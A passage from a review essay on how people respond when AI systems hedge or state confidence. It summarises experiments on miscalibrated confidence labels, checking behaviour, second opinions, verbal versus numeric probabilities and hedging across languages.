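With only the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often repeated the person's vague wording, so a wrong move sounded the same as a right one.

A precise description helped a lot even without a hedge, because participants could compare the piece the AI had placed with the one the person had asked for. AI explanations often don't help. In the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people who saw them were not consistently better at telling right advice from wrong. These descriptions gave people a fact they could check, rather than the reasons for an answer that an explanation usually gives.

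Since the hedged messages also included the description, the fair comparison is with the description alone. The researchers put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance fell from 59% to 34% on the hedged moves and from 79% to 74% on the right moves, where the change was not significant. As a result, people who never saw the board judged the moves about as well as those who did. The improvement over the description alone in telling right moves from wrong ones was significant under one of the paper's corrections for multiple tests but not under the stricter one.

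Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%, which resembles the wider caution in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People had a description to check each move against, and they did not accept far fewer right moves, as they would have if they had become more suspicious of every move. In both experiments, hedges may have worked partly by getting people to use information they already had or could easily find, though neither study tested this directly.

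Participants in the study by Poelitz and colleagues only said what they would do, and their choices had no consequences. Asking the AI to explain took no time and produced no reply. A real player who wants to finish the puzzle might let doubtful moves pass more often. The participants also hadn't written the instructions, so they may have been less sure than the original player which piece was meant. The researchers needed to know the right answers to decide where to place the hedges, and a working AI system doesn't know them.

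(In reviewing earlier research, Poelitz and colleagues describe Kim and colleagues' hedges as lowering acceptance without improving accuracy. In fact first-person hedges improved it significantly.)

### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

The fourth version in the table decided when to hedge using a signal that a working system could have. Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the person meant. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one piece has most of the probability and high when it is spread over many. They added a hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34, which is about the entropy of four equally likely pieces. With this threshold, the model hedged on about as many moves as it got wrong across all the recorded games.

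These hedges did not reliably help. When a move had a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49% if the move was right and from 57% to 41% if it was wrong, though the
 drop for wrong moves was not significant. Acceptance of wrong moves that the model failed to flag rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Overall, people were worse at telling right moves from wrong than with the description alone, but not significantly so.

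Of the 42 moves with a hedge, 29 were wrong, a hedge precision of 69%. About 64% of all moves in the study were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have had almost the same precision. On these moves, the model's stated beliefs had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Both kinds of hedge made people more reluctant to accept moves by the same amount, raising the response criterion c from −0.49 to about −0.14. Participants could not tell which kind they were getting. Their reluctance led to better choices only when the hedges were on the right moves.

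Kim and colleagues' random hedges, by contrast, were associated with better decisions. The difference may be that their participants could search the web, while people in the puzzle study could check a move only by reading the description, which the comparison group also had.

Poelitz and colleagues also found why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide. When they made the instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all became appropriately less certain. But when they added pieces that looked like the right one, the models made many more mistakes and became only slightly less certain. A model tended to settle on one of the similar pieces instead of dividing its belief between them. A hedge based on the model's own uncertainty will miss mistakes of this kind.

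In some other tasks, a model's confidence is a better guide to whether its answer is right. On the multiple-choice and trivia questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, the models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 or more, and people got better at spotting wrong answers when the wording matched that confidence.

### Confidence labels that match and mislead

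If people act on hedges whether or not they are informative, misleading hedges should do harm. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. Ten of the scripted suggestions were right. In a pilot, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

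Fregosi and colleagues call a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated suggestions, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the remaining five had suggestions with medium confidence. Calibration usually concerns many cases taken together, but here it means that confidence matched correctness on a particular puzzle. The calibrated puzzles show what people do when confidence labels perfectly separate right suggestions from wrong ones, and the miscalibrated puzzles show what they do when wrong suggestions are labeled high confidence and right ones low.

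Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the label matched and by 2 points where it misled. Most first answers in the second set were already wrong, so confident wrong advice had few right answers to change, which helps explain why accuracy didn't fall there.

The paper also measures two biases as odds. Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice, divided by how often they kept it. Conservatism bias is how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice, divided by how often they took it.

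| Suggestions | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence matched correctness | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Confidence contradicted correctness | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

A score of 0.46 means people gave up roughly one right answer for every two they kept. A 6.29 means they rejected right advice about six times for each time they took it.

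The scores for matching and misleading labels are almost the same numbers as those for high and low confidence, in a different order, because misleading labels marked wrong suggestions as confident and right ones as unconfident. People followed confident suggestions and ignored unconfident ones, so they did well when the label happened to match whether the suggestion was right.

People who simply believed every label would produce bias scores like these, though Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label was misleading. Their evidence is that participants rated suggestions with matching labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Participants acted on the labels even though eight matched and seven were misleading, which made them almost useless overall.

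The size of the gap between 20 points and 2 points is uncertain, because some of it could come from the puzzles themselves. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same suggestion and label.

### Do people notice misleading confidence?

People might correct for misleading confidence if they could recognise it. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI's average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. In all three groups it was right 70% of the time, slightly more often than people working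 alone (65%). Participants practised on ten photographs before judging 30 more.

In the first experiment, participants got no feedback. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most of the others thought the AI's confidence was about right.

People made worse use of the advice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. The AI with accurate average confidence raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People switched to wrong answers at a rate of 41% with the overconfident AI, compared with 28% with the AI whose average confidence was accurate. They switched to right answers at a rate of 17% with the underconfident AI, compared with 27% with the AI whose average confidence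 was accurate.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice round whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate. They also told participants whether their final answer was right after each practice photograph, and reported the AI's accuracy at the end of the round. This time, 32 of 42 people recognised the underconfident AI and 31 of 42 recognised the overconfident one.

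Knowing this did not significantly improve people's decisions. People with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers less often than in the first experiment (32% against 41%), but they also switched to its right answers less often (20% against 27%). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points in the first experiment. People with the underconfident AI did not follow it significantly more, though they should have once they learned that it understated its confidence. Their accuracy rose by 7.0 points, against 6.5 in the first experiment.

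In both groups, people who had been told about the problem with the confidence scores trusted the AI's predictions less than people who had not, although the AI was right just as often. Participants seem to have taken a fault in the scores as a fault in the answers. The disclosure worked like a hedge on everything the AI said. This comparison is tentative because the two experiments ran separately and participants were not randomly divided between them.

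### How informative a hedge needs to be

In these experiments, people generally acted on expressions of confidence without being able to judge their accuracy. They made better choices when the hedge was accurate, or perhaps when it led them to an accurate source. So whether hedges help people in practice depends largely on how informative real models' hedges are.

*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) measured how well hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones when models hedge without being prompted to. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2% of the time. Models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These rates imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong, and that the models hedged on 11 of those and on 6 of the right ones. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would check 17 and miss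 33 of the 44 mistakes.

Many of the questions left out information needed to answer them. The models stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing in only 5.7% of their attempts at these questions. Otherwise they guessed what the user meant, and they hedged on wrong guesses about as often as on other wrong answers.

The hedges in that study had an AUC of only 0.56. A model of decision-making in Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, shows how little such a signal can add even for an ideal user. The user is right with probability h on every question, and the AI is right with probability a. The AI's confidence is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, and s is the size of this gap in standard deviations. The ideal user follows the AI only when its confidence is high enough that it is more likely to be right than they are. Their accuracy is then

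h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + s)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] ÷ s − s ÷ 2

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the user sets aside for lack of confidence, and Φ(r + s) is the same share for its wrong answers. The first part of the formula covers cases where the user relies on their own answer, and the second covers cases where they follow the AI and it is right.

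In the earlier signal-detection example, the user is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 77% of the time.

| AUC of the AI's confidence | Accuracy of an ideal user |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 77.0% |
| 0.56 | 77.1% |
| 0.65 | 78.6% |
| 0.75 | 81.2% |
| 0.90 | 86.1% |

With an AUC of 0.56, the ideal user gains about a tenth of a percentage point over following the AI every time. With an AUC of 0.75, close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured for internal confidence, the gain is about four points. Real users would gain less, since they don't know exactly how far to trust the AI or themselves. The model also assumes that users can't look anything up, and that they are as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right.

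So a less accurate AI can be the better adviser. The same ideal user would be right 79.6% of the time with an AI that is right 74% of the time and has an AUC of 0.75, but only 77.1% of the time with one that is right 77% of the time and has an AUC of 0.56. Li and Steyvers found support for this in an experiment where 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most common. The AI gave a confidence score with each answer. Participants made better decisions when the scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, and in some cases a less accurate AI whose scores did this better helped them more than a more accurate one.

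### When the AI is usually right

The AI was right half the time in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues, and less often in the one by Poelitz and colleagues. Current models are right far more often on most questions people ask them, which changes the balance between the good and the harm a hedge does.

In Kim and colleagues' group with impersonal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the hedge improves overall accuracy by about 2 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, a randomly placed hedge would lower accuracy by 9 points. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2 points with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a loss of 2 to 3 points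 if the AI is right 90% of the time.

These figures compare hedged with unhedged answers within one group, so they leave out any caution that hedges create toward all of the AI's answers. First-person hedges look better when whole groups are compared. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people who saw these hedges would be right 86% of the time, and people who saw no hedges 83%. But half of that gain comes from a rise of less than two points in agreement with right answers, which could easily be chance. People would probably also treat an AI differently once they found it was usually right.

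When a model makes fewer errors, a smaller share of its hedged answers are also wrong. Suppose a model hedges at the rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, on 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, but is wrong only 10% of the time. It would hedge on about one answer in eight, and four out of five of those would be right. Users who replaced every hedged answer with their own would get more answers right only if they were right on more than 80% of those questions.

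## Where people turn when an AI hedges

People who don't act on a hedged answer may go back to their own earlier answer, look the question up, ask another adviser or put the decision off. Which of these they do matters as much as whether they set the AI's answer aside. Searching the web helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study. If they had instead asked a confident friend who was usually wrong, their reliance on the AI would have fallen just as much, but their decisions would have been worse.

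Most experiments let people choose only between the AI's answer and their own, but a few recent studies logged searches, showed people several advisers or let them decline to answer. None offered all of these choices at once, so their results don't show which one people would prefer.

### One's own earlier answer

In experiments by Fregosi and colleagues and by Li, Yang and colleagues, people answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they kept more of their wrong answers when the AI stated less confidence. This is good evidence that people return to their own answer after a hedge if they have just written it down and have no other source to consult. It applies less well to someone who asks a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer.

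*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* suggests that people don't rely less on their own view when they have a second adviser. Its 69 participants forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, and revised their forecasts after seeing advice. When they saw advice only from a company's AI, they gave it 65% of the weight and their own first forecast 35%. When they also saw advice from a personal AI assistant, they gave the company's AI 37%, the assistant 28% and their own forecast 35% again. The assistant's influence seems to have come entirely from the company AI's share. This is only a rough comparison, because the forecasting tasks differed and the estimates have wide margins of error. The experiment also did not vary whether the advice was hedged.

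### The AI's sources and the web

Checking is the most promising response to a hedge, since it can give people information that neither they nor the AI had. Kim and colleagues' participants reported searching the web more when answers had first-person hedges. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), a workshop pilot study, recorded clicks instead of relying on self-reports. Six participants saw a chatbot's answers to obscure quiz questions, and half of the answers opened with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a button that opened its source, which either supported the answer or was plainly unrelated. Participants could not search the web.

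Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers when the source supported them and 16% when it was unrelated. A hedge can therefore lead people to check a source, and what they find there affects whether they accept the answer.

These figures are very imprecise because the study had six participants, and the acceptance rates are also hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one, even though they should not have known which kind it was. Sohn and colleagues also did not report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the extra checking improved decisions.

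A much larger experiment found no increase in checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, following Kim and colleagues' design. Most participants had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. They saw answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong, with links to sources and a Google search panel on the same screen. The researchers logged clicks and searches.

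All participants saw the same answers, but the 48 people in each group saw the model's uncertainty in a different form:

- no uncertainty information
- one percentage for the whole answer, shown as a bar
- a percentage for each reasoning step, in a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it
- red shading on each word, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

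| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answer right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

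Shading individual words as a warning made people agree with the AI more. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the text. It may also have been a poor guide to errors. A word can have a low probability because the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways, and a false sentence can consist of very predictable words.

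The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. Link clicking fell from 55.7% to 31.8% and web searching from 34.2% to 24.7%. People in this group also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI (74.3% against 67.5%). One explained that they had not checked because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". People may have treated the diagram as a check, although it came from the same model as the answer. No group saw the diagram without the percentages, so it is unclear whether the percentages contributed to these changes.

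The paper gives conflicting figures for link-clicking. In one passage, people who saw the diagram clicked links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, that averages about 16%, half the overall rate of 31.8%. The results table appears to give 20.2% and 36.6%, which average about 28%, closer to the overall rate. For the group with no uncertainty information, the table has a margin of error that extends above 100%, which is impossible for a share of questions. The table may therefore count total clicks, including several by one person on the same question. In every version of the figures, people clicked less with the diagram than without it, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The search figures, 15.7% for right answers and 33.9% for wrong ones, are consistent with the overall search rate of 24.7%.

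No form of uncertainty information led to significantly more checking than giving none. One reason may be that these participants were already checking a lot. Even without uncertainty information, they said they had used their own web search for about half of their answers, compared with 19% in Kim and colleagues' group without hedges. The search panel was in front of them, and many explained that they already knew AI makes mistakes, so they had little need for a hedge to remind them.

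Uncertainty information may still have helped people choose what to check. Those who saw a percentage for the whole answer reported searching the web for 51.2% of the AI's wrong answers and 39.7% of its right ones. Those who saw the diagram also searched more often when the AI was wrong. The group with no uncertainty information showed no significant difference between wrong and right answers, but that doesn't establish that it differed from the other two groups.

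Checking did not guarantee a right answer either. One participant reported carefully verifying answers with web searches and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong. Some of the AI's links were broken or irrelevant, and lay readers may struggle to interpret a medical page even when they find the right one. When an AI hedges, the correct answer may be easy to look up if the question is about a capital city, but not if it is about a drug's approval history.

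### Choosing search before asking

Warnings may also affect whether people ask a chatbot at all. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 US adults in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. One group saw only the usual small-print line that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted health conversations and rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot, and using a traditional search engine, for each kind of task.

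The cards made people less comfortable with chatbots relative to search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with living with a condition such as arthritis (d = −0.30). With an effect of this size, there is about a 58% chance that a randomly chosen person who had read the cards would lean further towards search than one who hadn't. The cards had no significant effect for therapeutic support, healthy living or emotional companionship. For companionship, people preferred the chatbot to search whether or not they had read the cards. This makes sense, since a page of links is a poor substitute for conversation, and someone who wants company may not care much that a chatbot gets facts wrong.

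This is weak evidence that hedges lead people to search. Zhou and colleagues tested messages about chatbots in general, not doubts about a particular answer, and they asked about comfort but didn't observe what people did. They also subtracted one comfort rating from the other, so the result could come entirely from people feeling less comfortable with chatbots, even if they were no more inclined to search. In written comments, many participants said people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

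### Asking the same AI again

In ordinary conversations, the easiest response to a doubtful answer is to question the AI that gave it. Biswas and Lin looked for such questioning in nearly 100,000 conversations that users shared publicly or agreed to release. They found 368,644 replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user continued without visibly questioning it.

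Users questioned hedged answers slightly more often than unhedged ones. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and other features, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when an answer contained a hedge, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if users checked 20 unhedged answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 22 hedged answers for every 100 they accepted. When the AI refused to answer, the checking ratio was 83% higher and the disputing ratio was about twice as high.

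These are correlations, and models may hedge more on questions where users would query the answer anyway. The researchers detected hedges with a list of phrases, and in a small check only 72% of the matches were real expressions of uncertainty. Because the conversations varied so much, the true effect of a hedge could be larger or smaller than 10%.

In conversations about technical problems, users checked hedged answers a little more often than unhedged ones but disputed them less, perhaps because a tentative explanation of why a program crashes gives them less to argue with. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned the AI in about 70% of their replies or more. The 28.7% average therefore combines users who rarely question the AI with some who do so in most of their replies.

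Asking the same AI "Are you sure?" is a weak check, because its reply may repeat the original mistake. Asking for a source is more useful, but only 1.3% of the recorded answers contained a web address the user could open, while about 32% mentioned research, experts or some other authority. The records omit source panels that some products display separately. They also omit clicks and searches outside the conversation, so a user who looked up a hedged answer, found that it was right and moved on would count as having accepted it without question. The logs are therefore good evidence that most people don't openly question most answers, but they don't show how many check them elsewhere.

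### Another adviser

A second AI can offer a separate opinion, but it may disagree with the first. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes experiments in which people saw an AI's recommendation together with second opinions labeled as coming from either other people or another AI. How often the second opinions agreed with the AI affected both overreliance and underreliance on it, but not how appropriately people relied on it overall. The supposed source of the second opinions made little difference.

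In the main study of *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 participants saw advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Every AI was right 70% of the time, but the AIs made different mistakes. Participants made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks, but five AIs brought no significant improvement over one on any task.

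Agreement within the panel had a large effect. The table shows how people with three AIs responded when the majority contradicted their first answer, and how their confidence, measured on a seven-point scale, changed across all cases of each kind.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong | Confidence before and after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
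| Income | All agree | 90% | 79% | 3.90 to 4.41 |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 40% | 3.47 to 3.26 |
| Reoffending | All agree | 54% | 58% | 3.66 to 4.06 |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 25% | 3.69 to 3.46 |
| Dating | All agree | 59% | 68% | 3.86 to 4.26 |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 35% | 3.58 to 3.36 |

When an AI disagreed with the rest of a panel, people followed the majority far less often, whether it was right or wrong, and became less confident. A hedge that makes people warier of all advice has much the same effect. Trusting a divided panel less was partly sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often. But people were poor at telling a right majority from a wrong one, whether or not the panel was unanimous. On two of the three tasks, they gave in to a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

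When one AI in a panel of five disagreed with the other four, people's confidence stayed about the same. It fell significantly only when the panel split three to two, and then only on the income and reoffending tasks. Advice from a panel split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Someone who asks several chatbots to settle a doubt may therefore become less sure without getting a better answer.

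It is hard to say whether people facing a divided panel turned to the dissenting AI or back to their own judgement. Each question had only two possible answers, so when two AIs contradicted a person, the third had to agree with that person. Keeping the first answer and siding with the dissenter were therefore the same choice. Questions with three or more possible answers would separate the two explanations, because the dissenter could suggest an answer the person had not thought of.

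In both studies, people saw the extra opinions without having to look for them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* tested how often people make the effort to get one. The company's recommendation was on screen in all ten rounds, but participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see their personal assistant's. They got to see it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and 24.6% when it had ten. The drop partly reflects failed attempts. The share of rounds in which people tried fell less, from 53.6% to 42.4%, and more than half of the attempts failed under the tightest time limit. The codes also got longer as the game went on, so some of the drop may be due to participants getting tired.

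People differed greatly in how often they got a second opinion. Twenty of the 69 never got one in the ten rounds, and three got one every time. In the two rounds with the shortest codes, 29 people consulted the assistant both times, 28 never did and only 12 did so once. If chatbot users are similar, some would compare several AIs however sure the first one sounded, others would rarely do so even after a hedge, and a hedge could change only the behaviour of the people in between.

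In these experiments, a second opinion changed what people decided. But the researchers did not vary how sure the advisers sounded, so the experiments don't show whether hedging by an AI leads people to turn to a surer AI or a confident friend.

### Putting off the decision

Sometimes the best response to a hedge is to wait, even when the AI is probably right. Suppose a mistake would cost $500, and waiting a day would cost $50 but bring a reliable answer. Waiting is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. Someone whose AI is 70% sure should wait, even if they have no better idea of their own.

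Experiments on hedging almost never let people turn elsewhere. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues required people to answer yes or no to every question. Sohn and colleagues let people reject an answer without giving another, but their study doesn't show whether those people would have waited, guessed or asked someone else.

The closest evidence suggests that access to an AI makes people less willing to suspend judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who could ask an AI for advice with people who could not. Those without the AI were sometimes willing to suspend judgement. Being able to ask it nearly eliminated this willingness, even in a study of 310 people where every answer the AI gave was wrong.

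That comparison concerns access to an AI, not the wording of its advice. People may answer because the AI has given them something to say. If so, even a hedged answer could stop them from waiting. But a hedge could also remind them that "I don't know" is an option. To find out which happens, researchers could give people the same AI answers with and without hedges, let them postpone each decision for a small penalty, and count how often they do.

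## How the wording and form of a hedge change its effect

Researchers may disagree about how people react to hedges partly because they tested different kinds. The road managers in LeClerc's experiments made better decisions when they saw percentages. Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed forecasts slightly more when the forecasts came with a range. In Kim and colleagues' study, phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people rely less on an AI.

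### Words or percentages

In 1951, American intelligence officials reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. He later recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

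Some organisations have tried to give words like "likely" fixed meanings. NATO's 2016 standard for intelligence reports uses "likely" for chances of 60% to 90% and "highly likely" for anything above that. But even readers who know the standard may not learn enough from the word to make a decision. Suppose an AI's answer is "likely" to be right, a mistake would cost $100, and an expert would check the answer for $25. The check is worth buying if the chance of a mistake is above 25%. Under NATO's definition, that chance could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, so the reader can't tell whether to pay for the check.

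Published definitions also do little good if people don't look at them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several ways of presenting a similar American standard to 924 people. Without the definitions, people's interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets after the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the numbers in a table that people had to click on, or in a pop-up note, did not help much.

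A percentage avoids most of this confusion and lets people weigh the chance of a mistake against its consequences, as the road managers could. But it is useful only if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were no better than chance at separating its right moves from its wrong ones. Showing people "73%" based on such probabilities would suggest precision without helping them judge which moves were right.

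Numbers may also suit some readers less well than words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that scores from 0 to 100 depart from the way people naturally communicate, and they favour hedging words. When the psychologists Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells asked people how uncertain they were, verbal ratings predicted what people intended to do better than numerical ratings did. They concluded that numbers encourage deliberate, rule-based reasoning, while words leave more room for intuition. If so, a person may repeat a figure of 20% correctly and still act on a feeling that the risk is small. Many of LeClerc's participants did something similar when they left roads unsalted at a 20% chance of freezing.

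Words also convey more than a probability. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" significantly changed what people did, while impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but" did not, even though it would be hard to assign the two phrases different probabilities.

### How strongly to hedge

A moderate hedge could be a good compromise between a faint one, which people may not notice, and a strong one, which may leave them with nothing to act on. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 participants play Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board a clue refers to. A simulated language model helped them, using wording that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, however accurate the model was.

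This does not justify hedging moderately on everything. An AI that adds "it's probably" to every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to check. They would correct far fewer mistakes by looking up the same number of answers, as with the random hedges in the earlier worked example.

Codenames may also have favoured medium uncertainty, because its clues are ambiguous by design and "it could be" fairly describes almost any guess. The same words would mislead in an answer about the capital of France. It also isn't clear that higher trust was an improvement when the model was inaccurate, even though performance was better too. Each of the three uncertainty levels had only about 52 people, and each combination of wording and accuracy had fewer.

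Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that people judged a model's answers more accurately when the strength of the wording matched the model's confidence. Neither study compared matched wording with a medium hedge on every answer. The results are compatible if medium wording works well for answers in which a model has medium confidence. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

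### Hedges in different languages

The strength of a hedge also depends on how people normally speak. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include a phrase expressing a degree of certainty. The researchers sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty, using human raters for GPT-4o and a program trained on those ratings for the Llama models.

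GPT-4o expressed certainty differently across languages, in line with patterns that linguists had already documented. About 59% of its phrases in Japanese expressed weak certainty, compared with about 4% in English. In Mandarin, 80% expressed strong certainty, compared with 42% in English.

To see how people respond to such phrases, Rathi and colleagues recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. They left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak phrases in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Under each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely". They chose between using the AI's answer and looking up the answer themselves later.

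The first row of the table shows how often people chose to use answers that expressed strong certainty. The second shows how often GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers were wrong when they expressed strong certainty. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on the answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
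| GPT-4o was wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedges much more in Japanese, but this may not make Japanese speakers safer from overreliance. The bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues call this discounting the hedge, meaning that people treated it as less of a warning. Japanese speakers often say "I think" or "maybe" where an English speaker would make a plain statement, so these phrases may be a weaker sign of doubt in Japanese.

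A sensible reader would react differently to identically worded hedges depending on how often the hedged answers are wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 answers and hedges on 15 of those 20. If it also hedges on five right answers, 75% of its hedged answers are wrong, and people should take the hedges seriously. If it instead hedges on 45 right answers to be polite, only 25% of its hedged answers are wrong.

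A habit of ignoring polite hedges may not be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't account for people also relying more on strong phrases in Japanese. Different raters judged the phrases in each language, and they agreed with one another only moderately, so some phrases rated weak in Japanese may express more certainty than those rated weak in English.

### Answers with no marker

Participants relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" even more often than on answers whose openings expressed strong certainty. Zhou and colleagues had found the two about equal in their smaller study in English. In both studies, people treated answers without any marker as ones they could use.

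People treat a plain answer as a confident one, so it is a poor neutral baseline. Comparing hedged answers with plain ones in an experiment could make the hedge's effect look larger than it would beside an answer that people took as neutral. For the same reason, removing phrases such as "I'm certain" from a chatbot's replies would not, alone, make users much more careful.

The effect of the marker may be smaller in ordinary use. Rathi and colleagues showed people only the opening words, whereas someone who reads a whole answer can also consider whether it makes sense. Participants who chose to look up an answer did not have to do it, so in practice people could rely more on hedged and plain answers alike.

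### Doubt from chance and doubt from missing knowledge

Researchers call doubt due to chance aleatoric uncertainty and doubt due to missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty, much as Bhatt and colleagues separated noisy data from a lack of data. The distinction should affect how much weight people give the advice. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate someone's medical costs for the coming year. Both may misjudge the average cost for such a patient, and an unexpected illness would shift both errors by the same amount. The earlier formula for the best weight on advice still applies, but its error variances should cover only the misjudgements, because the illness affects both estimates equally.

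If the person's typical misjudgement is $2,000 and the AI's is $1,000, the best weight on the AI is 0.8, whether unexpected illnesses typically change the costs by $500 or $5,000. But if the AI has seen few similar patients and its typical misjudgement rises to $2,000, the best weight falls to 0.5. So doubt due to missing knowledge is a reason to rely less on the AI, while doubt due to chance usually isn't, though it may be a good reason to set money aside. The exception is when the person knows something the AI treats as chance, such as an operation planned for the spring.

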